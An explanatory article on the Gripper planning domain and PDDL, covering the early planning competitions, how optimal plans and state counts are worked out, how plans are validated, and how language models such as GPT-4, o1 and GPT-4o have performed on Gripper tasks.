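# Classical planning problems such as Gripper as tests of whether language models represent goals and actions

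## Planning problems, the early planning competitions and the Gripper domain

Classical planning is a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, given a description of the starting situation and a list of the available actions. "Classical" refers to the simplest case, in which the planner knows everything relevant about the starting situation, each action always has the same outcome, and nothing changes unless an action changes it. In Gripper, one of the smallest problem families in the field, a robot with two hands has to carry balls from one room to another.

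Researchers have written programs to solve planning problems since around 1970. A competition in 1998 gave them a common notation and set of test problems, and in the 2020s other researchers began giving these problems to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Part of the interest was practical, since many companies would like models to carry out long jobs without supervision. Planning problems also state their goals and actions explicitly, which makes them appealing for studying the harder question of whether a model that writes a correct plan represents the goal and the actions in any sense, or got the answer some other way.

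### States, actions, goals and plans

A *state* is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. Planners treat any fact missing from the list as false, so a state leaves nothing open. An *action* has *preconditions*, the facts that must be true for the action to be possible, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. A *goal* is also a list of facts, usually a short one, and any state that contains all of them will do. Alarnaouti, Baryannis and Vallati (2023), in *Reformulation Techniques for Automated Planning*, write this with sets. An action *a* is possible in a state *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, that is, when every precondition is among the facts of *s*. Taking the action produces the state

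(*s* \ eff⁻(*a*)) ∪ eff⁺(*a*)

or in words: strike out the facts that the action makes false, then add the ones it makes true. Everything else carries over.

Planning researchers write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, using two files. The *domain* file defines the kinds of fact and the actions, and it stays the same for every Gripper problem. The *task* file describes the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Helmert's lecture slides, *An Introduction to PDDL*, use a Gripper task with two rooms, four balls and two hands. At the start, the robot and all the balls are in `rooma` and both hands are free. The goal consists of four facts, one for each ball being in `roomb`, and does not specify where the robot ends up.

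The domain has three actions. In Helmert's version, with the variables renamed and his *pick-up* shortened to the competition's *pick*, the first is:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (room ?from) (room ?to) (at-robby ?from))
  :effect (and (at-robby ?to) (not (at-robby ?from))))
```

If the robot ("robby") is in one room, it can go to another. Afterwards it is in the second room and no longer in the first.

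```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?ball ?room ?hand)
  :precondition (and (ball ?ball) (room ?room) (gripper ?hand)
                     (at-ball ?ball ?room) (at-robby ?room)
                     (free ?hand))
  :effect (and (carry ?hand ?ball)
               (not (at-ball ?ball ?room)) (not (free ?hand))))
```

The robot can pick up a ball with a given hand if the robot and the ball are in the same room and that hand is free. Afterwards the hand holds the ball, so it is no longer free, and the ball is no longer in the room.

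```
(:action drop
  :parameters (?ball ?room ?hand)
  :precondition (and (ball ?ball) (room ?room) (gripper ?hand)
                     (carry ?hand ?ball) (at-robby ?room))
  :effect (and (at-ball ?ball ?room) (free ?hand)
               (not (carry ?hand ?ball))))
```

The robot can put down a ball it is holding, which leaves the ball in the robot's current room and frees the hand.

Suppose the robot begins by picking up `ball1` in `rooma` with its left hand. All the preconditions hold in the starting state, so the action is possible, and it changes exactly three facts:

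| Fact | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `(carry left ball1)` | false | true |
| `(at-ball ball1 rooma)` | true | false |
| `(free left)` | true | false |
| `(free right)` | true | true |
| `(at-robby rooma)` | true | true |

While the left hand holds `ball1`, the description lists no room for that ball. The robot cannot pick up `ball2` with its left hand because `(free left)` is false, but it can still use its right hand.

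A *plan* is a sequence of actions. It is *executable* if each action is possible when its turn comes, and *valid* if it is executable and ends in a state that meets the goal. Picking up `ball1`, moving to `roomb` and dropping it there is executable but not valid, because it leaves three balls behind. Carrying the balls over one at a time is valid but takes more trips than necessary. An *optimal* plan is a valid plan with the lowest possible cost, which in Gripper means the fewest actions (eleven for four balls).

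### The 1998 and 2000 competitions

In the 1990s each research group had its favourite domains, which tended to make its own planner look good. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, organised a direct comparison of planners at the June 1998 conference on Artificial Intelligence Planning Systems (AIPS) in Pittsburgh. The entrants needed a common language, so the committee he chaired produced PDDL, drawing on older notations such as STRIPS (1971). *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the manual that the committee issued that October, explains that the language should express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning which facts there are, which actions are possible and what they change. Most planners also needed advice about which actions to use for which goals. The committee deliberately left this out, and conceded that the omission gave the notation an "almost perverse aura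 of neutrality". A Gripper file therefore defines the possible actions and their effects but gives no advice about which actions to choose.

Nine or ten teams had planned to enter the main track, but PDDL kept changing in the months before the event, the other demands were also heavy, and only five planners competed. McDermott (2000), in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition*, judged the competition a partial success. It confirmed substantial progress in some parts of planning, but the attempt to find domains for other forms of planning failed.

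The web page *AIPS Competitions* gives a total of 155 problems in six domains, though other counts are slightly higher. The first round had 140 of them, with thirty each from Logistics, Movie, Mystery and Mystery Prime, and twenty from Gripper. In Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. The two Mystery domains were also transport problems, with limited fuel, but McDermott disguised them by giving the objects and actions meaningless names. People who test language models began using much the same method about 25 years later.

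Alarnaouti, Baryannis and Vallati attribute Gripper to Jana Köhler. She was also on the team that built IPP, one of the five planners in the 1998 competition. Torralba and Croitoru, in *Planning Systems and the IPC*, describe that year's benchmarks as mostly traditional ones, "sometimes modified to fool planners/their inventors". Gripper did fool a few planners. The hardest of its twenty tasks has only 340 possible actions, counting every combination of ball, room and hand separately. Each ball adds eight actions (pick or drop, in either room, with either hand), and moving adds four, because the domain allows a move from a room to itself. So the hardest task has 42 balls, which would fit a series that starts at four and goes up by two.

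Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table by lifting one block at a time, is older than the planning competitions but was not used in the first, in 1998. It was added for the second, which Fahiem Bacchus ran at the AIPS conference in Breckenridge, Colorado, in 2000. That competition had five domains: Blocksworld, Logistics (also used in 1998), the card game FreeCell, the scheduling of machine parts, and Miconic-10, in which an elevator collects passengers and takes them to their floors. The elevator company Schindler Lifts made Miconic-10 public so that the organisers could use it, according to the competition page of ICAPS, the conference series that succeeded AIPS. The same page lists 15 competing teams, though other accounts give 16.

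Bacchus (2001), in *AIPS 2000 Planning Competition*, reported systems that were orders of magnitude faster than those of two years before. Some of the most striking times were in Blocksworld, where TALplanner solved problems with 500 blocks in little more than a second, according to its Swedish developers, the WITAS Project. TALplanner ran in a separate track that let builders add their own knowledge of each domain by hand, so the result is weak evidence about general-purpose planners. Still, at least one person at the conference remarked that Blocksworld was no longer interesting even as a benchmark, though it later became one of the usual tests for language models. The organisers of the 2002 competition already considered Logistics and Blocksworld well-worn, and combined them into a new domain, Depots, in which trucks move crates and hoists stack them, as ICAPS's *Competition Domains* explains.

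### Why an easy problem interested planner builders

A child could solve Gripper by having the robot take two balls across at a time. Yet only one planner in the 1998 competition, HSP, solved tasks with more than 12 balls, and it did so by carrying a single ball on each trip. IPP got further than it otherwise would have by ignoring one of the robot's hands. All the planners except HSP slowed down exponentially as the number of balls grew. The size of the tasks cannot explain this, because in Logistics at least one planner solved every first-round problem with fewer than 10,000 possible actions, and every Gripper task had far fewer than that.

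The problem was difficult because the planners had no way to use the fact that the balls are interchangeable. On the first trip of the four-ball task, a person would sensibly take any two balls. A program that treats every name as different has twelve options, because any of the four balls can go in the left hand and any of the remaining three in the right. With 42 balls it has 1,722 options, all equally good. Each later trip multiplies the choices again, and the number of possible states at least doubles with every ball added.

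Planners of the time also had a more technical problem with Gripper. Four of the five built in some way on Graphplan, a mid-1990s planning program that lays out alternating layers of facts and actions. Several actions can share a layer if they do not interfere with each other. Graphplan starts to search for a plan once all the goal facts appear in the last layer and no two of them conflict. If the search fails, it adds another layer and searches again. In Gripper, this search starts far too early. Any two balls can be in the other room after three layers of actions (pick up, move, put down), so no *pair* of goals conflicts, and the four-ball task looks solvable at three layers when it really takes seven. The planner then has to rule out every near-solution at three, four, five and six layers. Adding balls widens the gap between the first search and the real solution, and increases the number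 of near-solutions. STAN, a planner by Maria Fox and Derek Long, could establish that at most two balls can arrive in one step, but it did not account for the steps needed to fetch the next two.

Fox and Long later made STAN exploit symmetry, so that it could avoid trying interchangeable objects one by one, and this made Gripper much easier. The 1998 entrants remarked that no human would write out a Gripper solution as a list of steps with named balls. People would give a method (take two, come back, repeat until none are left), which works for any number of balls without comparing alternatives. This complicates using Gripper as a test of planning, because a correct list of steps may look the same whether it came from a search or from such a method.

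### Language models and the appeal of planning problems

A *language model* is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding program picks one, appends it and runs the network again, and repeating this produces whole answers, including plans. The numbers that the network computes as it processes a text are its *activations*. They change with every input, while the adjustable numbers stay fixed after training. Researchers with access to the network can record or alter the activations. Models often do better on hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, which are called *written reasoning* or chain of thought. A *reasoning model*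 is a language model that developers have trained further, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to produce long written reasoning before it answers. Unlike the builders of the 1998 planners, developers don't program a list of facts or a search procedure into a language model, so if it has anything similar, it acquired it in training.

Planning problems appeal to people who evaluate language models largely because checking a plan takes no judgement. A short program can start from the initial state, test each action's preconditions, apply its effects and compare the final state with the goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, contrast this with the usual evidence that systems built on language models can plan: an overall success rate, another model's verdict, or a persuasive explanation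 that may not match how the system reached its answer. A success rate alone doesn't show whether a system reached the goal after an illegal step or failed because of a single violated precondition. In their tests, the model reads the task in ordinary prose while a hidden PDDL version determines whether each action is possible. Ten of the fifty tasks have no solution, to test whether the model notices. Difficulty is also easy to adjust. Adding balls to a Gripper task doesn't change the rules, so if a model succeeds with ten balls and fails with twenty, misreading the rules is unlikely to be the cause. The domain file names every fact and action, so researchers know what a model would have to keep track of, such as whether the left hand is free after the third step, and can look for it in the model's activations. These tests are less realistic than some alternatives, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and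 colleagues acknowledge. Tests on websites or in simulated households are closer to the work people want done, but a failure there may come from a clumsy interface as easily as from bad planning.

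## Building problems whose best and worse solutions are known

Gripper is simple enough that the length of the shortest plan can be worked out with pencil and paper. Suppose the robot and *n* balls start in room A, and the goal is to have all the balls in room B. The robot has to pick up every ball at least once and put it down at least once, which makes 2*n* actions. It can carry at most two balls per crossing, so it has to cross from A to B at least ⌈*n*/2⌉ times (the brackets mean rounding up). Between one crossing and the next it has to come back, which adds ⌈*n*/2⌉ − 1 return moves. So every valid plan has at least

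2*n* + 2⌈*n*/2⌉ − 1

actions. Taking two balls at a time, with a single ball on one trip if *n* is odd, needs exactly this many and is therefore optimal. The formula comes to 3*n* − 1 when *n* is even and 3*n* when it is odd. The robot doesn't have to go back after the last delivery, because the goal only mentions the balls.

Carrying one ball at a time also works. The picks and drops stay the same, but the robot now crosses *n* times and returns *n* − 1 times, for a total of 4*n* − 1 actions. With four balls the two plans look like this:

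| Step | Two balls at a time | One ball at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | pick ball1 rooma left | pick ball1 rooma left |
| 2 | pick ball2 rooma right | move rooma roomb |
| 3 | move rooma roomb | drop ball1 roomb left |
| 4 | drop ball1 roomb left | move roomb rooma |
| 5 | drop ball2 roomb right | pick ball2 rooma left |
| 6 | move roomb rooma | move rooma roomb |
| 7 | pick ball3 rooma left | drop ball2 roomb left |
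| 8 | pick ball4 rooma right | move roomb rooma |
| 9 | move rooma roomb | pick ball3 rooma left |
| 10 | drop ball3 roomb left | move rooma roomb |
| 11 | drop ball4 roomb right | drop ball3 roomb left |
| 12 | | move roomb rooma |
| 13 | | pick ball4 rooma left |
| 14 | | move rooma roomb |
| 15 | | drop ball4 roomb left |

The formula agrees with lengths that others found by computer search. The benchmark by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues has eight solvable Gripper tasks with optimal lengths of 5, 9, 11, 15, 17, 21, 23 and 29, which are the formula's values for two to eight balls and for ten. *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) lists the first seven tasks from the 1998 competition at 11, 17, 23, 29, 35, 41 and 47 actions, which are the formula's values for even numbers of balls from four to sixteen. For the hardest task in that series, with 42 balls, the formula gives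 125 actions, compared with 167 for a robot that carries one ball at a time.

### Why a grader has to execute the plan

The eleven-action plan in the table is one of many equally short plans. On the first trip, the robot can pick up any of four balls and then any of the remaining three, use either hand for the first ball, and put the two down in either order. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 versions of the first trip. The second trip has 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, so there are 48 × 8 = 384 optimal plans. For any even number of balls, the count is *n*! · 2ⁿ, where *n*! is the number of orders in which the robot can pick up the balls, and each pair of balls adds a factor of four for the choice of hands and the order of dropping. Six balls already allow 46,080 optimal plans. With an odd number of balls, the robot has a spare hand on one trip, and there are more optimal plans than this formula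 gives (144 for three balls, where *n*! · 2ⁿ is 48).

A grader that compared a model's answer with one stored optimal plan would reject 383 of the 384 optimal plans for four balls. Storing all 384 wouldn't be enough either, because a grader usually has to recognise longer valid plans too. There are infinitely many of these, since the robot can move back and forth between the rooms any number of times before it picks up a ball.

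The number of states is much easier to handle. Helmert and Röger count them by the number of balls in the robot's hands:

2 · (2ⁿ + 2*n* · 2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n*(*n* − 1) · 2ⁿ⁻²)

The 2 in front is for the robot's two possible rooms. The terms in brackets are the numbers of states with no ball in hand, with one, and with two. The powers of two in them are the numbers of ways to distribute the remaining balls between the rooms. For four balls, the total is 2 · (16 + 64 + 48) = 256. A plan is a path through these states, and a program can follow it without having seen the plan before.

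The usual program for checking plans is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) first wrote it for the third planning competition, in 2002, where it had to check several thousand plans. McDermott had already built a simple checker, but PDDL was growing to include actions that take time and quantities that change continuously, and people no longer agreed in every detail on what a plan meant. VAL also helped with that disagreement. Howey and colleagues note that few people read a formal definition closely, but anyone can run a plan through a program and see whether it passes.

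To check an ordinary Gripper plan, VAL only has to execute the actions in order and compare the final state with the goal. Suppose a model writes the eleven-action plan but omits the return move in step 6. The first five actions work, but the next is to pick up `ball3` in `rooma` while the robot is still in `roomb`. Because `(at-robby rooma)` is false, the plan is not executable. A plan that stops after step 5 is executable and fails only the final comparison, with two of the four goal facts still false. VAL reports the first failing step and the preconditions it violates, so researchers can tell these two mistakes apart.

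VAL has faults, but there is little reason to distrust its verdicts on Gripper. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that VAL could confuse two different facts, such as `(P OA OB)` and `(P O AOB)`, which are identical once the spaces are removed. They used this to construct wrong plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected a correct plan containing an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 of the competition problems they tried. They wrote a replacement and proved it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. On 22 Gripper plans, VAL, the replacement and another validator all gave the same verdict, and removing the spaces between Gripper names like `ball1` and `rooma` can't cause the same confusion.

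Errors are more likely to arise before validation, when another program turns the language model's text into a list of actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ask for one action per line, and if a model instead writes short instructions in ordinary English, they try to convert them. They classify a plan that names a nonexistent object as malformed output rather than a planning mistake.

### Finding the optimum and scoring longer plans

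Most domains have no convenient formula, so a program has to find the shortest plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used *breadth-first search*. The program lists every state the robot can reach with one action (the first layer), then every new state it can reach with two (the second layer), and so on. The first layer to contain a goal state gives the optimal length, because the search has already covered every state reachable with fewer actions. In four-ball Gripper, the first layer has nine states (the robot can pick up any of four balls with either hand, or go to the other room with empty hands). The second layer has twenty, twelve in which the robot holds two balls and eight in which it has taken one ball to the other room. The first goal state appears in layer 11, so the shortest plan has 11 actions. If the search runs out of new states without reaching a goal, the task has no solution.

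Once the optimal length *L*\* is known, a natural score for a valid plan is *L*\* divided by the plan's length. An optimal plan scores 1, and an invalid plan scores 0. The 2008 International Planning Competition scored plans in much the same way. According to its *Evaluation schema*, planners had thirty minutes per problem, speed within that limit didn't matter, and the organisers intended to write specialised solvers to find each problem's optimal cost. A separate track was for planners that were supposed to return only optimal plans. In that track, a planner that returned even one plan longer than necessary lost all its points for that domain.

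In four-ball Gripper, carrying one ball at a time scores 11/15, or about 0.73. The score rises only slightly for larger even numbers of balls, to 0.74 for ten and 0.75 for 42. For odd numbers it starts a little higher (0.82 for three) and falls towards 0.75. So a model that never uses its second hand would lose about a quarter of the points on tasks of almost any size.

An average score is harder to interpret. If a model averages 0.73 over a hundred four-ball tasks, it may have solved every task by carrying the balls one at a time, or it may have solved 73 tasks optimally and failed the other 27. To distinguish these cases, a report needs the success rate as well as the score, and preferably the plan lengths. The lengths can be especially informative in Gripper, where 15 actions for four balls suggests one ball per trip.

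### Tasks that common habits get wrong

Someone who has seen a few Gripper solutions could solve the standard task by habit. A researcher can change the starting state or the goal, without changing the domain file, so that the same habit produces a plan that is too long or doesn't work.

Suppose the robot starts in A and has to take four balls from A to B and two others from B to A. In the best plan, it takes two balls to B, brings back the two that belong in A, and then delivers the last two. This takes 15 actions (12 picks and drops and three moves). No plan is shorter, because four balls need two trips from A to B, with a return in between. If the robot finishes the deliveries to B first, it needs 11 actions for those and five more to bring the other two balls to A (two picks, a move and two drops), for a total of 16. If it starts with the deliveries to A, it needs 17, because it first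 moves to B with empty hands.

Carrying one ball per trip can be combined with either order of work, and each combination has its own length:

| | Two balls per trip | One ball per trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brings balls back on the return trips | 15 | 19 |
| Finishes the deliveries to B first | 16 | 22 |

The quality score barely separates the 16-action plan from the 15-action one (15/16 is 0.94). Adding balls widens the gap. With ten balls going one way and eight the other, the best plan has 45 actions and the plan that finishes the deliveries to B first has 52. A 15-action plan for the six-ball task is only weak evidence of looking ahead, since a robot could produce one by never leaving a room with an empty hand if some ball there belongs in the other room.

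With a third room, the robot has to choose which balls to carry together. Suppose two balls in A must go to B and one must go to C, and the robot can travel between any two rooms in one move. If it takes both balls for B first, it needs five actions to deliver them, one to return to A and three to deliver the last ball, for a total of nine. If it starts with one ball for each room, it drops the first in B, moves to C, drops the second, returns to A and delivers the remaining ball to B, for a total of ten.

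Judging a plan only by its first load can wrongly mark it as poor, because a mixed first load can also lead to a nine-action plan. The robot goes to C first, drops the C ball, returns to A with the B ball still in its hand, picks up the second B ball and delivers both.

The test is cleaner with two balls for each room. Pairing the balls by destination takes four picks, four drops and three moves (to B, back to A, and to C), or 11 actions. If the first load is mixed, the best possible total is 13. A robot that delivers both balls before going back to A makes three moves, and the two balls still in A need two more. A robot that goes back with one ball still in hand has room for only one of the two waiting balls and has to make an extra visit to A, so it also needs at least five moves. Putting a ball down in the wrong room doesn't help, because it adds a drop and a pick.

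Other variations test whether a plan depends on the starting state. If two of the four balls are already in B, the shortest plan has five actions, and a recited four-ball plan fails as soon as it tries to pick up one of the delivered balls in A. If all four are already in B, the shortest plan is empty, though a plan that picks up a ball and puts it straight down again is still valid. The quality score doesn't cover this case, because the empty plan scores 0/0. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a planning task so that the goal is false at the start. Researchers who want to include such a task need a separate scoring rule, such as giving the empty plan 1 and every other plan 0.

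Deleting one fact, `(free right)`, from the starting state makes the right hand unusable, since it is neither free nor holding anything. The robot then has to carry the balls one at a time, so the previously wasteful 15-action plan for four balls becomes optimal. A model that still writes the standard 11-action plan violates a precondition at the plan's second step.

If `(free left)` is missing as well, the task has no solution. The robot needs a free hand to pick up a ball, but it can free a hand only by dropping a ball it has already picked up. It can only move between the rooms, so a breadth-first search finds two states and stops. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues include a task of this kind and a second unsolvable one, which adds a rule to the domain that the robot can't enter a locked room. The correct answer to both is to declare the task unsolvable. In these tasks, as in the one with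 an empty solution, a model goes wrong by writing out the usual picks, moves and drops. Grading only by whether the goal holds at the end would miss this mistake in the empty-solution task, where the balls are already in place.

### Plan length and difficulty

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call the length of the shortest plan a poor measure of how hard a task is. Their models did about equally well on Logistics and Blocksworld, although the shortest plans had up to 63 actions in Logistics and no more than 14 in Blocksworld. Long Gripper plans repeat one simple pattern, while a short Blocksworld plan can require more thought because achieving one part of the goal may get in the way of another.

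A standard example has three blocks. C is on top of A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions: take C off A, put C down, pick up B, put it on C, pick up A, and put it on B. Someone who starts with the first part of the goal will clear A and put it on B, which takes four actions. They then have to take A off again to put B on C, which brings the total to ten. In standard Gripper, delivering one ball never forces the robot to undo the delivery of another.

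Plan length also depends on what counts as one action. Alarnaouti and colleagues discuss *macros*, which are fixed sequences of actions that a planner treats as single actions. With a macro for taking two balls across (two picks, a move and two drops), the 125-action plan for 42 balls shrinks to 41 steps, made up of 21 loaded crossings and 20 return moves. The robot still does the same work. The shorter plan may or may not be easier to find, because the macro has a separate version for each pair of balls and way of holding them, and these versions add to the choices at every step.

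Helmert and Röger give the clearest evidence that difficulty depends on the method. Two of the best optimal planners of the time solved no more than eight of the twenty Gripper tasks from 1998, and plain breadth-first search solved the same eight quickly. FF, a planner that accepts any valid plan, not just the shortest, solved all twenty in a few milliseconds. Helmert and Röger showed that even almost perfect estimates of how far each state was from the goal would hardly have helped the optimal planners.

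Their argument concerns A\*, a common search method. For each state, A\* adds the number of actions taken so far to an estimate of the number still needed, and it examines the states with the smallest totals first. The estimate must never be too high. To prove that a plan of length *L* is optimal, A\* has to examine every state with a total below *L*, since any of them might lead to a shorter plan. Even if the estimate were exactly one action too low for every state except the goal, where it can't go below zero, A\* would have to examine every non-goal state on an optimal plan, because each has a true total of *L* and so an estimated total of *L* − 1. An estimate that close is far more accurate than is realistic in practice.

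When a Gripper problem has an even number of balls, every state with an even number in each room lies on an optimal plan, except the two states in which all the balls are in one room and the robot is in the other. Balls in the robot's hands count as being in its room. A\* therefore has to examine three fewer than half of all the states, which is 125 of 256 for four balls and 5,046,269 of about ten million for sixteen. If the estimate is three too low, these figures rise to 246 and 10,092,510, so A\* has almost no advantage over breadth-first search. When the number of balls is odd, an error of one is enough to make A\* examine all but three of the states.

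The result applies only to A\* and similar methods that rely on such estimates and treat every ball as different. A planner that recognises the balls as interchangeable needs to track only how many are in each place, which leaves 8*n* states for *n* balls. With 42 balls that is 336 states, compared with about four quadrillion if each ball is counted separately. Helmert and Röger note that Gripper tasks of any size then become easy to solve optimally. The hard part for the other planners was proving that no shorter plan existed, which a language model doesn't have to do when it writes out a plan.

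Length still matters for language models because each extra action is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each action right 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of each other, it will complete an 11-action plan about 90 per cent of the time and a 125-action plan about 28 per cent of the time, even if the longer task requires no new idea. A falling success rate on larger Gripper tasks may therefore come from slips in copying names and keeping track of the hands, rather than from trouble deciding what to do. Comparing tasks of equal length helps to separate these causes. Delivering five balls in the ordinary way takes 15 actions, as do the task with balls to bring back and the four-ball task with one hand out of use. Four balls take 11 actions whether they all go to B or two of them go to C, but only the three-room version requires the robot to choose the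 right pairs.

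## How language models have done on Gripper

*On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, two early reasoning models that OpenAI released in 2024. Each model was tested on ten tasks from each of six domains. One domain was Grippers, a variant of Gripper that allows more than one robot. The prompts gave the rules and tasks in English.

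GPT-4 solved seven of the ten Grippers tasks but found a shortest plan for only two. One of its plans included an unnecessary robot move. o1-mini solved eight tasks, all with shortest plans, and o1-preview solved nine, seven of them with shortest plans. With only ten tasks, the rise from seven solved to nine could easily be luck, but the rise in shortest plans from GPT-4's two to o1-mini's eight is harder to attribute to luck.

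(The study's table of errors doesn't quite fit these rates. It lists eight non-optimal plans for GPT-4, which only wrote seven valid ones, and two for o1-mini, which should have none. The numbers would make sense if the table counted failed plans as non-optimal for these two models but not for o1-preview.)

o1-preview's only failure came on what should have been the easiest task. Both balls were already in room 1, where they had to end up, so the correct answer was to do nothing. GPT-4 and o1-mini got this right. o1-preview took room 2 to be the goal and wrote a plan for moving the balls there. Wang and colleagues classify the mistake as a misreading of the goal, which is fair, but a model that simply expected every task to need some work might make the same mistake. One case can't separate the two explanations.

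GPT-4 broke a rule in all three of the Grippers tasks it failed. Neither o1 model broke a rule in Grippers, though o1-mini misread the goal once and once wrote a plan that didn't reach it. The o1 models therefore seem better at keeping track of the robots' hands and positions, but they did not show the same improvement in Barman, a more demanding domain. Its robot bartender also has two hands, and there are further rules about which glasses are clean and what is in the shaker. Each of the three models broke a rule in all ten of its Barman plans.

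### GPT-4 in 2023

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found similar results for GPT-4 in an earlier study, *LLM+P*. They gave the model twenty Grippers tasks in English and checked its plans by hand. They ran each task three times: with no example, with one worked example from the same domain, and with *Tree of Thoughts*, in which a program repeatedly prompts the model to suggest and rate possible next steps, then continues from the best. The table shows these results alongside the 2024 ones.

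| Year | Model and method | Tasks | Valid plans | Optimal plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | GPT-4, no example | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| 2023 | GPT-4, one example | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| 2023 | GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| 2024 | o1-mini | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 2024 | o1-preview | 10 | 9 | 7 |

The worked example made no clear difference. Tree of Thoughts did much worse than asking for a plan directly, although the 200-second limit per task may have contributed.

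Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 translate each task into PDDL and gave the result to a classical planner. After seeing one example translation, GPT-4 wrote files from which the planner could solve all twenty tasks. Apparently, then, GPT-4 could restate the starting state and the goal even in tasks where its own plan failed, and its errors arose somewhere between reading the task and writing out the steps. Without the example, none of its translations worked. In a Blocksworld file that Liu and colleagues print, GPT-4 invented the name of a fact and left out part of the starting state. An example helps with at least the first of these errors.

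### A larger study of older models

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published the most detailed test on Gripper in October 2026. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. All four models were more than a year and a half old by then, and none had been trained for long written reasoning as o1 and its successors were. The team chose them to evaluate prompting methods that other researchers had designed for such models. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what a model of late 2026 can do, but they are more useful for showing how a language model goes wrong in Gripper.

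GPT-5 wrote the English descriptions from the hidden PDDL files, and the researchers checked them by hand. The instructions forbade hints, so if a ball was in a room the robot couldn't reach, the description had to say only which room the ball was in. Random identifiers replaced object names like `ball1` to make it less likely that a model could recall a published plan. The actions kept their ordinary names, so a model could still recognise the domain.

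There were eight solvable Gripper tasks, with two to ten balls, and two unsolvable ones. In the *offline* condition, the model had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. Each of the four models tried every task once with each of six methods:

- *Direct prompting* asks for the plan straight away.
- *Zero-shot chain of thought* first asks the model to think step by step, then asks for a plan based on what it wrote.
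- *Plan-and-Solve* first asks for an outline of four to ten subgoals.
- *Step-Back* first asks for six to twelve general constraints that apply to the task.
- *Self-Refine* has the model criticise and revise its own draft, for up to three rounds.
- *Tree of Thoughts* builds the plan in up to six stages. At each stage the model proposes three continuations of each partial plan and scores them, and the program keeps the two best partial plans.

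In the *online* condition, the model acted as an agent, taking one action at a time in a simulated world. There were three agent designs, which made 96 online attempts at the solvable tasks, compared with 192 offline. The results for Gripper, pooled over all models and methods, were:

| | Offline | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executable | 47.9% (92 of 192) | 38.5% (37 of 96) |
| Successful | 46.4% (89 of 192) | 37.5% (36 of 96) |
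| Best combination of model and method | 100% (8 of 8) | 100% (8 of 8) |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised | 27.1% (13 of 48) | 0% (0 of 24) |

Gripper was the second easiest of the five domains offline and the easiest online. But these figures are averages over four models that performed very differently. Across all five domains, GPT-4o solved 61 per cent of the solvable tasks offline and GPT-4o-mini solved 17 per cent, so a Gripper average of 46 per cent may not describe any of the four models well.

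At least one combination of model and method solved every solvable Gripper task, including the one with ten balls. These perfect scores also need some caution, because they were picked out afterwards as the best of 24 combinations offline (twelve online), and each combination attempted only eight tasks, once each. A system with an 80 per cent chance of solving each task would solve all eight about one time in six. The perfect scores do show that models like these could solve the longer tasks at least some of the time.

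The choice of prompting method mattered less than the choice of model. Across all domains, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5 to 77.5 per cent, but with only 40 solvable tasks and so many comparisons, none of the differences between methods was statistically reliable. Tree of Thoughts lowered the success rate of three of the four models while using about 22 times as much text as direct prompting. It had also done poorly on Grippers in 2023. Gripper seems particularly unsuited to the method because the balls are interchangeable, so scoring one choice of ball against another doesn't help.

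### Broken preconditions and missed goals

Of the 103 offline attempts that failed on solvable Gripper tasks, three were executable plans that didn't reach the goal, and the other 100 were not executable. A few of those 100 may have been malformed, but malformed outputs made up only 1.3 per cent across all domains. So the great majority must have contained an impossible action, such as picking up a ball with a full hand or in a room where the robot isn't.

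The low rate of malformed plans also makes simple copying errors an unlikely cause. The random identifiers are awkward to copy, but a model that got a character wrong would usually have named a nonexistent object, which counts as malformed. A model could still have used one real ball's name in place of another's, which the validator would record as a broken precondition if the ball were somewhere else.

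Occasional mistakes are enough to produce a failure rate above half, so the rate doesn't show that the models had little idea what to do. If a model wrote plans of the shortest possible length and had about a 95 per cent chance of choosing a possible action at each step, 47.9 per cent of its plans for these eight tasks would be executable. It would write an executable plan for 78 per cent of the two-ball tasks and 24 per cent of the ten-ball tasks. This calculation is rough, because the failure rate pools strong and weak models and a model's mistakes are probably not independent.

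Of the 92 executable plans, 89 reached the goal, but this doesn't show that the models kept track of the goal and lost track of only the state. A plan with an impossible step fails, and the score doesn't record whether its other steps led toward the goal. Many of the hundred non-executable plans could also have had the wrong goal. It is also hard to miss the goal in ordinary Gripper without breaking a rule first, because a robot that keeps picking up balls in one room and dropping them in the other will reach the goal unless it stops early or moves them the wrong way.

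In Logistics, where packages have different destinations, 41.1 per cent of the offline plans were executable but only 30.2 per cent succeeded, so about a quarter of the executable plans left at least one package undelivered. The models almost never missed goals in Gripper, probably more because its goals are simple than because of any general strength in the models.

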